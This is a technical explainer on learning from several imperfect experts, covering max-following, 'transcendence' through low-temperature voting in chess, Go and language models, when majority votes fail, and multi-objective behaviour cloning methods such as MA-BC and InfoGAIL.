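When several experts have the same value, max-following may follow any of them, and the choice can matter a lot. Hussing and colleagues give an example with three experts whose values are all 0 at the start. Following one leads to a state where another can earn a point on nearly every remaining step, while following either of the other two earns nothing. All three choices fit the definition of max-following, and they all satisfy the guarantee because the best expert alone would also earn 0.

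Ties are common when rewards are rare. If a robot gets 1 point for closing a window and nothing for coming close, an expert that never closes it has a value of 0 in every state it reaches. Neither max-following nor one-step look-ahead then gives the learner a reason to prefer one such expert over another, even if one always reaches the handle and another could close the window from there. The learner would discover that the two can close the window together only if it switched from the first to the second at the handle.

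When rewards are rare and at least one expert sometimes succeeds, these methods have an advantage over reinforcement learning without experts, which may train for a long time before it earns its first reward. In a version of the button task that rewarded only success, RPI, MAPS and MAMBA all scored about three times as high as reinforcement learning alone. With weak experts, RPI beat MAPS and MAMBA at opening a faucet and closing a window. When rewards were frequent, reinforcement learning alone overtook the pure imitation methods late in training on most tasks.

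### Experts who can't take over on demand

Whether a person could serve as an expert depends on the number of handovers. In the experiment with the simulated HalfCheetah robot, MAMBA used 1,000 rounds with 128 handovers each, or 128,000 in total. RPI used 100 rounds with four runs each, so an expert took over at most 400 times, apart from a few complete runs at the start. A patient person could manage 400 handovers in a simulator. On a real road, many handovers would happen when the car was already in trouble, because the learner drives badly at first.

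A learner that has only recordings and their rewards can estimate an expert's value in the states that expert visited. In other states it has to extrapolate, and the value estimates for the nearly optimal Cheetah expert seem to have failed there. Suppose a taxi driver has never driven on a highway. A network might still predict a high value for them there, based on their good results in town, and max-following would then choose them on the highway without any evidence of how they drive there. The lemma still holds for the true values, but the learner can't determine those from the recordings alone.

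Hidden information is a problem even if the experts are always available. In the example of the pedestrian whom only the expert can see behind a parked van, the value of that street is high for the expert because the expert brakes when necessary. The learner gets that value only if it hands control to the expert. If it has to drive by itself, the look-ahead policy may steer the car toward streets that are safe only for a driver who can see behind parked vans. RPI includes the learner's own value in the baseline, but this helps only partly because the baseline still uses the expert's value wherever that is higher. A developer can avoid the problem by running only experts restricted to the learner's observations, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their driving program.

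## Can a learner beat its experts without any reward signal?

Max-following uses rewards to measure which expert does best from each state. A learner that never sees a reward can sometimes still beat all its experts by taking the action they take most often in each state. This works when the experts make different mistakes, so that any particular mistake is rarer than the right action.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence*. A model transcends its experts if it earns a higher average reward than every expert who produced its training data. Their theory covers an idealized case with k experts. For each input x, such as a chess position, expert i picks an output y from a finite list with probability fᵢ(y | x). Each training example comes from one expert chosen uniformly at random. The learner has unlimited data and trains with cross-entropy. A reward r(x, y)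 scores the outputs at test time, but the learner never sees it.

### Why sampling never beats the best expert

Cross-entropy training reproduces the frequencies in the data, so the learner ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If the learner samples its outputs from f̄, which is policy mixing with equal weights, its expected reward is

R(f̄) = E[Σ_y r(x, y) · (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)] = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

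The second step swaps the order of the sums, which is possible because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. The learner's expected reward therefore equals the average of the experts' expected rewards. The learner matches the best expert only if all the experts are equally good, and it never does better.

The same proof works for any fixed weights, but it fails if the weights depend on x, for example because each expert provides more of the data in situations they handle well.

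### How a low temperature turns the mixture into a vote

Temperature, written τ, is a setting that changes the probabilities after training. Language models usually apply it by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches 0, the power grows without limit, so every lower probability shrinks toward 0 relative to the highest one. In the limit, the most probable output gets all the probability, and outputs tied for first share it equally.

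The paper's formula instead exponentiates the probabilities themselves, so it doesn't return the original mixture at τ = 1. Both formulas have the same limit as τ approaches zero, and the proofs depend only on that limit.

If each expert has one fixed action for a given situation, the most probable action is the one with the most votes. An expert whose action varies splits their vote among the actions they take. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when taking the actions with the most votes earns more reward than every expert gets. Whether it does depends on the reward, so the learner can't check this condition from its data.

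A learner can beat even a single expert, but only if the expert's errors vary. The demonstrator from the first section picks the best of four actions 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A learner that samples from these probabilities is also right 85% of the time, while one that always takes the most probable action is right every time. If the expert always makes the same mistake in a given situation, that mistake is the most probable action there, and the learner copies it.

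Complementary experts can also produce transcendence. Suppose there are three equally likely regions and four possible actions, one of which is right. Each of three experts always acts correctly in a different region and picks at random in the other two. The table shows the action probabilities in expert 1's region.

| Action | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
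| Each wrong one | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Each expert is right with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(1/4) = 50%. A learner that samples from the mixture of their policies is also right 50% of the time. Lowering the temperature τ to 0.5 raises its accuracy to 75%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 96%. Accuracy approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. The learner doesn't have to know which expert is the specialist, because the other experts' random guesses spread evenly over the four actions, leaving the specialist's action with the highest probability.

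With k experts of this kind, the right action leads every wrong one by 1/k, so the vote is always right with unlimited data, but a small lead is hard to detect when data is limited. In the example with three experts, about 20 recordings of a situation make the expected lead over a given wrong action twice its standard deviation. With 100 experts, each a specialist in a different region, reaching the same ratio takes about 20,000 recordings.

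### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter chess models, called ChessFormers, on games from Lichess, an online chess site. One model learned from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each model takes the moves so far as text and predicts the next characters, but is not given the board or the rules. The result of each game appears only at the end of its transcript, so the model can't use it to choose a move.

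Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The researchers had estimated each level's rating from games against other bots on Lichess. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95% against one rated 1000. The two models surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its players at any temperature.

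Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues had noticed the same effect earlier. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes nine models, each trained to predict the moves of players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. Every model played better than the players it imitated. The researchers compare the model trained on 1100-rated players to a committee of those players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

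### Which positions carry the gain?

A weak player may play reasonably well until one blunder decides the game. If different players blunder in different ways, a low temperature should help most in positions where a blunder is likely. In one of the paper's examples, Black has a single rook move that avoids a heavy loss, and lowering the temperature shifts nearly all the probability to that move.

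Zhang and colleagues measured the gain for the model trained on players rated up to 1000. The model played 100 games at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they also drew 100 moves at a temperature of 1, and they used Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each move. The low temperature raised this probability by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to 39.95%, and by over 5 points in some positions. At the low temperature, the model's move matched Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

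The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from large gains in a few positions. But a gain of 5 points is only a little more than twice the average, so small gains in many other positions may matter as well. The gains also can't be added up over a game, because over 38 moves they would total 82 points, which is impossible for a model that still loses more often than it wins. Stockfish's estimates don't account for the mistakes this model will make later, so it probably loses much of what it gains with one move.

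### Does the vote need diverse players?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They think random errors explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

They measured diversity by the entropy of the moves played in a position, scaled to be 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. They took a million games from each dataset and used only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. The average entropy fell as the rating limit rose, as they had predicted.

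Three datasets are weak evidence for a trend, and entropy doesn't distinguish varied mistakes from varied good moves. Entropy would also fall if stronger players found the best move more often. A small artificial test supports the explanation more directly. Five experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

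The third model might also have failed because a network of its size can't play better than about 1500. Later work makes this less likely and shows that removing errors from weak data doesn't replace better data. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) took copies of all three ChessFormers, and of a model of equal size that had learned from players of all ratings, and trained them further on grandmaster games. The copies of the model that had learned from all ratings played much better. *CHSM8* (2026) matched a newer chess model, trained only to predict moves, against the ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500, with both always choosing their most likely legal move. The newer model won 163 of 200 games and lost 7, a difference of about 363 rating points. Its developers had expected a large gap because of the weaker players in the ChessFormer's data.

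The vote is also less literal in chess than in the theory, because after about 15 moves nearly every position in the data is unique and has only one recorded move. The network has to pool moves from similar positions, and the theory doesn't explain which positions the network treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues show that the network's internal representation groups positions by which side is winning. This suggests that the network can pool experience across games, but not that it counts the votes correctly.

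### The same test in Go

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested a network from the Go program KataGo that predicts human moves. The network takes as input the rank of the player to imitate, with kyu ranks for weaker players and dan ranks for stronger ones. They tested it at three ranks, each against a program of about the same strength. At each rank, the network played 200 games using its most probable moves and another 200 using sampled moves.

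| Imitated rank | Wins with the most probable move | Wins with sampled moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

When the network played its most probable move, it was much stronger than the rank it imitated. Its opponents were programs, so the results depend on how well the programs' ranks match human ranks, but the margins are large.

When the network sampled its moves, it played worse than the players of the rank it imitated. In theory, a perfect learner would be as good as the average expert in each position. Hsueh and Ikeda suggest that the network hasn't learned the players' probabilities perfectly, and that one terrible move can lose a game. A low temperature therefore removes both the experts' errors and the learner's. Comparing a model at low and high temperatures overstates how much it gains from voting among its experts,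 so the fair comparison is with the experts themselves.

Zhang and colleagues found that language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered reading comprehension questions better at low temperatures. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training data, so this test doesn't show transcendence.

### Removing errors, selecting specialists and combining knowledge

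*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to beat its experts. In skill denoising, the experts' independent errors cancel out, as in the chess experiment. In skill selection, the model follows different experts on different topics. In skill generalization, the model combines what several experts know to answer questions that no single expert can answer.

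They tested all three with invented facts, so the language models couldn't already know the answers. The facts connect about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities through 54,500 relations, such as where someone died. Simulated experts wrote short texts about these facts, and a model trained on the texts had to complete sentences about the facts.

In the denoising test, each expert knew some of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model was right more than 80% of the time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer and 80 give wrong ones. If there are 40 plausible wrong answers, only about two experts give each one, so the right answer is the most common.

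This result requires many experts. Each expert repeats the same false beliefs in every text, so more texts from one expert would add no new information about which beliefs are false.

### When does each expert provide the right data?

Selection can produce transcendence even at a temperature of 1 if experts contribute more data in the situations that they handle well. For two experts a and b, let g_a(x) and g_b(x) be their shares of the data for input x, and r_a(x) and r_b(x) their expected rewards there. The mixture earns g_a r_a + g_b r_b. Since the shares add up to 1, it beats expert a only if

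E[g_b(r_b − r_a)] > 0

and it beats expert b only if

E[g_a(r_a − r_b)] > 0

Adding the two inequalities gives the condition of Abreu and colleagues:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

In other words, the expert with the higher reward must tend to be the one who contributes more data.

Suppose a taxi driver acts correctly 90% of the time in town and 60% on the highway, a truck driver does the reverse, and the two settings are equally common. Each driver is right 75% of the time, and so is their mixture if both contribute equally in each setting. If each contributes 90% of the data where they are stronger, the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87% of the time and beats both. If each contributes 90% of the data where they are weaker, the mixture is right only 63% of the time.

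The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose instead that, everywhere, one driver is right 90% of the time and contributes 90% of the data, while the other is right 60% of the time. The left side of the condition is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, the same as in the successful case, and the mixture is still right 87% of the time. But the better driver alone is right 90% of the time, so the mixture does not beat that driver. To guarantee transcendence, both of the original inequalities must hold.

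In the selection test, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert an accuracy s for each topic. An expert wrote down a fact with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, this probability equaled the expert's accuracy on the topic. At α = 0.9, an expert who knew nothing about a topic wrote down a tenth of its facts. The model's accuracy rose with α. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

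This setting is meant for topics on which nonexperts share a misconception. As the paper describes it, though, the experiment gave nonexperts random false beliefs, which would tend to differ from one another, so voting probably helped as well. A shared misconception would require a higher α. If 10 of 100 experts know a fact and the other 90 all believe the same false one, the right answer is the most common only if α is above 0.89. If only one expert knows the fact, α has to be about 0.99.

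Frisoni and colleagues used chess to test selection between real styles of play. They argue that models trained on everyone's games show "mode-averaged behavior", which suppresses rare but effective moves. They trained a separate network on the games of each of ten grandmasters, then combined the five best networks and added a component that chooses which two to rely on at each point. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the combined model scored 15.0 percentage points higher than the model they started from, while the best single network scored 11.5 points higher. The combined model also beat a single network trained on all the grandmasters' games, and combinations of networks trained on random mixtures of those games.

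The experts here are the networks, which are far weaker than the grandmasters they imitate. The combined model beat the best network by 3.5 points, while the networks' results varied by about 4 points between runs. The method also relies partly on rewards, because Frisoni and colleagues used results against Stockfish to choose the five networks.

### Questions that no expert can answer

Suppose one expert knows which city a person died in, and another knows who governs that city. Neither can say who governs the city where the person died, but a model trained on both could. To test this, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert only one topic, then asked the model questions that required facts from two topics. To teach the model the form of such questions, they included 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could know in its training data.

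The model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Describing the single facts in more varied wording raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate answer first, it was right more than 60% of the time. Writing down that answer turns the problem into skill selection, since each of the two steps is a question that some expert can answer.

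Abreu and colleagues explain generalization by a preference for simple solutions. A model can memorize every two-step fact separately, or it can store the single facts and learn to combine them. Combining becomes simpler once the two-step facts outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed complexity of learning how to combine them. The experiment had more two-step facts (80,000) than single ones (54,500), yet the model failed on most new questions unless it wrote down the intermediate step. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, without a sudden switch from memorizing to combining.

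Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Skill generalization comes closer, but in these tests each answer still combined two facts that experts had written down.

### When the most common action is wrong

The most common action can be worse than a random one, but there is a limit to how much worse. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, prove it for questions with at most ℓ right answers. Suppose a sampled answer is wrong with probability a, and the most probable answer is wrong. The most probable answer then has a probability of at most a, and so does every right answer. The right answers together have probability 1 − a, so

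1 − a ≤ ℓa, which gives a ≥ 1/(ℓ + 1)

Wherever the most probable answer is wrong, sampling is therefore wrong at least 1/(ℓ + 1) of the time. So over all questions, choosing the most probable answer is wrong at most ℓ + 1 times as often as sampling. It can at most double the error rate when each question has one right answer, but can nearly triple it when there are two. For example, if 33% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left, 33% pass it on the right and 34% drive into it, a learner that samples crashes 34% of the time, while one that takes the most common action crashes every time.

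Shared mistakes cause this kind of failure. In the example with three experts and three regions, suppose the two experts outside their own region both take the same wrong action instead of guessing at random. The wrong action then gets two votes and the right action gets one. Each expert is right a third of the time, and so is a learner that samples from the mixture, but a learner that picks the most probable action is always wrong.

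Adding voters doesn't correct errors that share a cause. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability of a situation where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If low sun blinds drivers on one day in ten and makes each of them wrong 70% of the time, a large majority vote will be wrong on about one day in ten, even if they rarely err on the other nine. As with averaging, correlation limits what extra voters add. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

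Different chess players make some of the same blunders. When a player makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues note that Maia still makes many human-like blunders.

Language models share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A student trained on all 15 models' answers and run at a temperature near zero would presumably repeat most of these mistakes.

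A lone correct expert loses the vote when others agree on a wrong answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 answers per question from each of three language models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, but at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in 43% of cases. Selecting it requires some other sign of quality, such as a checker or a value estimate. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the 16 answers could have succeeded.

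A learner can also give its experts' votes unequal weights. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that learned weights improved the combined answers of several language models by exploiting differences in their errors, rather than by relying on the few best models. But learning such weights normally requires questions with known answers, which amount to a reward signal.

### Votes on steering angles and on plans

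The theory assumes a finite list of actions. When actions are continuous, experts rarely choose exactly the same one, so almost every action gets a single vote. Dividing the range into bins solves this, but the bin width can change which action wins. Suppose two drivers steer 20 degrees left, and three others steer 19, 20 and 21 degrees right. Left wins by two votes to one if the bins are 1 degree wide, but right wins by three to two if they are 5 degrees wide and centered on 20 degrees. A policy that outputs a single bell curve has only one peak, at the mean, so sampling from it at a low temperature amounts to averaging the experts' actions.

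When there is one correct steering angle, the vote can work well if the bins are suitable. In the earlier example, four drivers on a curve made independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and sampling from the bins left errors as large as a single driver's. With enough recordings, the most common bin is the one around the correct angle, so a near-zero temperature removes nearly all of the error.

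A vote at each step can also combine actions from different plans into one that fails. Suppose three electric-car drivers pass three charging stations on a long road, and each stops at a different one. At every station, two of the three drive on, so a learner that takes the most common action never stops and runs out of power. A learner that samples from the experts' actions at each station skips all three with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. Lowering the sampling temperature to zero therefore raises the chance of failure from about 30% to 100%, even though every expert's plan was good.

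The problem disappears if the learner can see how much charge is left. When a car reaches the last station with a nearly empty battery, the only similar recording is of the driver who stopped there, so the most common action is to stop. The ChessFormers have a similar advantage because they see all the earlier moves of the game.

Even with the full history, a vote at each step doesn't always choose the most common plan. Suppose four of ten drivers take the highway, and the other six take side streets and then split evenly between three routes. The learner chooses the side streets by six votes to four and ends up on a route that only two drivers took. A vote on whole routes would choose the highway, although the most popular route isn't necessarily the fastest.

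## What if the experts want different things?

A vote among experts makes sense if they share a goal and differ only in how well they pursue it. If one driver values speed and another values safety, each can drive well by their own standard and still act differently at a yellow light. The best action is undefined until someone decides how much weight each goal gets. MEGA-DAgger's score fixes the weights in advance, but *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) identifies situations in which reducing several goals to one is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

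Driving tests show this kind of trade-off. *PersonaDrive* (2026) instructed a simulated driver to use a conservative, neutral or aggressive style. Switching from conservative to aggressive raised its average speed by 19.8% and lowered comfort by 15.7%. The three styles' overall driving scores were within 2.4% of each other, so the scores give little reason to prefer one style over another.

### The Pareto front

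One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. A policy on the front can't improve on one goal without getting worse on another.

Suppose four policies have speed and safety scores of (9, 2), (6, 6), (5, 5) and (2, 9). The third is not on the Pareto front, because the second beats it on both goals. The other three are on the front, and choosing among them is a matter of preference. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) leaves that choice to a person after training.

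Sheebaelhamd and colleagues study a learner that sees recordings of the experts but no rewards. They assume that every expert's policy is on the front, although the experts weigh the goals differently. The learner has to produce policies on or near the front.

### Why a mixture can be worse on every goal

Their proof that cloning pooled data can fail even with unlimited data uses only one state and three actions. One expert always takes an action that earns 1 point for speed and none for safety. The other always takes an action that earns 1 point for safety and none for speed. A third action, which neither expert takes, earns 5/6 of a point for each goal. If each expert contributes half of the recordings, the cloned policy takes each expert's action half the time and averages 1/2 point per step on each goal, which is 1/3 of a point less than the third action earns.

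In this example, following one randomly chosen expert for the whole trip would also earn half a point per step on average. The loss arises because the two experts are far apart on the front, and the average of their results lies below it. No method could have found the third action from these recordings, so the example supports reproducing each expert separately rather than expecting a good compromise.

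Switching between experts during a run can make the results worse. One of the paper's test tasks is a Y-shaped maze with two 10-step branches, with gold at the end of the right branch and a gem at the end of the left. Every move in the stem, including the fork, has a 10% chance of ending the run with nothing. From the fork, an expert who wants gold and an expert who wants the gem each get their prize 90% of the time. A learner that flips a coin at the fork and follows one expert to the end gets each prize 45% of the time, and no policy starting there can do better on both.

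Suppose both experts contributed equally in every state, so the cloned policy in effect flips a new coin at every step to decide which expert to follow. In the right branch, the gold expert walks on and the gem expert turns back, so the learner moves back and forth at random. From the first cell of a branch, it reaches the end before returning to the fork with probability 1/11. Each visit to the fork therefore leads to a prize with probability 0.9/11, or 8.2%, and ends the run with probability 10%. Otherwise the learner returns to the fork. It eventually gets a prize 8.2/(8.2 + 10) = 45% of the time, which is 22.5% for each prize. If it flipped the coin only once, it would get a prize 90% of the time, or 45% for each.

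Pooling demonstrations can also hurt when operators differ in their habits rather than their goals, as with the nut-and-peg robot. In *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026), a real robot that placed and stacked objects succeeded 48.6% of the time when trained on 150 demonstrations from one operator, but only 22.2% of the time when trained on 50 from each of three. Here too, the operators may have differed in skill as well as habits.

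### How single states connect neighboring policies

If there are two goals, you can plot each policy's results as a point on a graph with one goal on each axis. The points that policies can reach fill a polygon, and its corners are the results of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The Pareto front is the part of the boundary where more of one goal means less of the other. Two policies on the front are neighbors if a single edge of the polygon connects their points.

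For every edge of the front, there are weights that make all of its points equally good and better than any other point. Adding up the rewards with these weights, say 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for safety, gives a task with a single reward, and both neighbors are optimal for it. Each neighbor therefore takes an optimal action in every state, and so does any policy that copies one neighbor in some states and the other in the rest. If the neighbors differ in k states, changing the action in one state at a time turns one neighbor into the other through k − 1 intermediate policies, all on the front. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call this sequence a Pareto path.

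Li, Ju and Shroff showed in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) that neighboring policies almost always differ in only one state. Their proof assumes that no two policies have the same results. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found exceptions in Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game in which a submarine takes longer to reach more valuable treasure. The exceptions arise because several policies in the game have identical results.

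Mixing neighbors is therefore harmless, but mixing experts who are far apart can do harm. The gold and gem experts in the maze are not neighbors, because runs can start anywhere and a policy that leaves by the nearest exit when it starts in a branch does better than the average of the two. These experts must disagree in all 20 branch cells as well as at the fork, since a gold expert who starts in the left branch has to turn back, though the paper describes the fork as the only place where they disagree. The Pareto path theorem doesn't limit the number of states in which two distant experts disagree, so whether they mostly agree depends on the task.

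### How MA-BC divides the data

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm is called MA-BC, short for Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning. It has three steps:

1. It finds every state where the recordings of two experts show different actions, and marks it as disputed.
2. It collects all the recordings from the remaining states in a common pool.
3. For each expert, it clones a policy from the common pool plus that expert's own recordings.

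The result is one policy per expert. The fast driver's policy learns only from the fast driver at yellow lights, but it learns from both drivers on an empty straight road, where both hold the lane.

An earlier method, *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024), includes or excludes whole people. It starts with a score for how a group performed, such as the number of traffic incidents. It estimates how this score would change if a given person replaced a randomly chosen one, and imitates only people who would improve it. Someone must decide what is desirable before training. The method also discards everything an excluded person did, including the actions everyone agrees on.

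### How many recordings are needed

The guarantee for MA-BC is that, on average over datasets, no other policy beats an expert's learned policy by more than ε on every goal, where

ε = C · S/(e(1 − γ)²N) + D/(e(1 − γ)²n)

S is the number of states where all the experts agree, and D is the number where they don't. N is the total number of recordings from all the experts, n is the number from this expert, and e is about 2.718. As before, γ discounts later rewards. C measures how well the experts' visits overlap. It is the highest ratio, over the shared states, of the share of time this expert spends in a state to the share of all recordings that come from that state.

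The second term is easier to derive. If the expert spends a share p of the time in a disputed state, n independent recordings all miss that state with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share of time that the learner spends there without a recorded action to copy is at most about p(1 − p)ⁿ, which never exceeds 1/(en). Summing over D such states gives a bound of D/(en). One mistake can reduce later rewards by up to 1/(1 − γ), and converting shares of time into total reward multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ). In the shared states, the learner can use any expert's recordings, so N replaces n, and C corrects for states that the other experts visit less often.

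Suppose there are 1,000 states, 20 of them disputed, and we accept an ε of 1. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total for each goal is 10. Cloning each expert separately requires 1,000/(0.01e), or about 36,800 recordings from each. The table shows how many recordings each expert must provide under MA-BC if they all provide the same number.

| Experts | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,800 | 36,800 |
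| 10 | 4,340 | 7,950 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,460 |

With ten experts and good overlap, MA-BC needs less than an eighth of the recordings. It still needs at least about 740 from each expert, however many others join, because only that expert can show what to do in the 20 disputed states.

C is highest, at N/n, when an expert visits a shared state that no other expert reaches. N/n is 2 for two experts and 10 for ten, and the formula then gives the same 36,800 recordings as separate cloning. However, the formula applies the worst state's ratio to all the shared states. The proof would also work with the average ratio, and one state out of 980 that only one expert visits would hardly change that average.

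Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from recordings and outputs one policy per expert can improve on these two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case. A real dataset would have to be larger than the table suggests, because successive moments of one drive are not independent.

### Tests on grids and a simulated quadcopter

The grid experiments used the Y-shaped maze, Deep Sea Treasure and Resource Gathering, where the goals are to collect gold, collect gems and avoid enemies. In each task, two programs served as experts, each pursuing only one goal. The researchers measured how far the learned policies fell short of the front and averaged the results over 100 trials. The policy cloned from the pooled data never reached the front in any task. Separate cloning and MA-BC both approached it as the data grew, and MA-BC needed fewer recordings. MA-BC's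 lead grew when runs began from more varied places, which made the experts visit more of the same states.

In Deep Sea Treasure, the pooled policy acted at random in all the disputed states. The nearest policy on the front acted at random in only one state, where it chose between two adjacent treasures.

MA-BC showed a weakness in a test with only five runs from each expert. In cells that the time-saving expert had not visited, the algorithm used actions from the expert who wanted the best treasure. Most of these actions were useful, but in four cells they led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 runs from each expert, the time-saving expert had visited three of those four cells, so MA-BC detected the disagreement there and used that expert's own actions instead.

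The same weakness could be dangerous on a real road, because MA-BC treats a state as shared until it finds a disagreement in the data. If the cautious driver never drove on black ice while recording, and the fast driver crossed it at 80 km/h, the cautious policy would learn to cross it at that speed too.

Continuous states never repeat exactly, so MA-BC adds a second expert's recording to the first expert's data if two conditions hold. The state must be within a distance δ of one the first expert recorded, and the two actions must differ by no more than the first expert's action could change over that distance. For example, if a driver's steering changes by at most 3 degrees per meter, a recording from half a meter away qualifies only if its steering is within 1.5 degrees of the driver's.

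One test used a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and four controls. An agile expert put three quarters of the weight on holding position tightly and one quarter on a relaxed, energy-saving mode, and an economical expert did the reverse. A large δ made the economical policy much better when there was very little data, but a small δ was best with plenty of data, because the borrowed actions were slightly wrong and more data didn't correct them. The best δ was already smaller with 100 samples than with 40. This version has no guarantee, and the test used each expert's true control rule, which a real learner wouldn't know, to calculate how quickly that expert's actions can change.

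### What MA-BC can't decide

MA-BC requires a label identifying the expert who made each recording. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also describe a version that infers these labels. It links two actions in disputed states if they occur in the same run, then treats each group of linked actions as one expert's. The probability that some links are missing is at most (K − 1)(1 − p)ᴺ, where K is the number of disputed states, N the number of independent samples and p the chance that a sample contains a given link. For 20 disputed states and p = 1%, this bound is 12% after 500 samples and less than 0.1% after 1,000.

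With three or more experts, this version also assumes that no two of them ever take the same action in a disputed state, so if the only actions are left, straight and right, there can be at most three experts. Each expert must also be perfectly consistent. If the cautious driver brakes at one yellow light and speeds through the next on the same trip, that trip can cause this version to treat the two drivers as one.

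Mistakes are a problem even if the learner knows which expert acted. The theory allows an expert to vary between actions that are equally good for its goals, but not to make mistakes. If each recording has a 1% chance of a random mistake, a shared state with 100 recordings has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and MA-BC will probably mark that state as disputed. As the dataset grows, MA-BC pools data for fewer and fewer states, until it is hardly different from cloning each expert separately.

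MA-BC also doesn't choose among the policies it produces. With unlimited data, each policy becomes a copy of its expert, so none can be expected to beat the expert it imitates. A car owner who wants something between the fast driver and the cautious one gets only a copy of each. Picking one of the two at random before each trip gives a compromise on average, but each trip is still either fast or cautious.

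Other methods try to construct the policies in between, but they need more than recordings of actions. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) combines policies that each specialize in one goal, using the value estimates and stored experience from each specialist's training. A human driver can't supply those. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) infers rewards from limited expert data, then produces a range of compromises. With either method, someone still has to pick a policy from the range.

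### One policy with a style setting

A developer can train one policy with an extra input for the style, instead of a separate policy for each expert. If the recordings are labeled with the experts' names, the name can be that input. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) did this with a robot that folds T-shirts. Changing only the operator's ID made the network fold shirts in visibly different ways, each resembling how that operator folds. The network did better than one trained without IDs, even when it received no ID at run time.

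In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) showed how a learner can find styles without names or labels. Their method extends GAIL, which rewards the learner when another network can't distinguish its behavior from the experts'. InfoGAIL picks a random code for each practice run and keeps it until the run ends. A third network predicts the code from the states and actions, and the policy gets more reward when the prediction is right. To get that extra reward, the policy has to behave in recognizably different ways for different codes.

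The main test used 80 recordings of people passing another car in a racing simulator, some on the left and some on the right. InfoGAIL's two codes came to represent the two sides. The guessing network assigned 81.9% of the experts' recorded moments to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method. Plain GAIL passed on the right, then swerved left after passing the other car. No expert drove this way, even though most of plain GAIL's individual actions resembled an expert's.

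In a separate test without codes, the learner drove slightly farther than the human expert, 1,227 units compared with 1,204, but only with an extra reward for speed. Without it, the learner drove 1,124. The developer also has to set the number of codes in advance, and nothing ensures that the codes match differences a user cares about. With only two codes, the learner might divide a mixed dataset into left and right rather than fast and safe.

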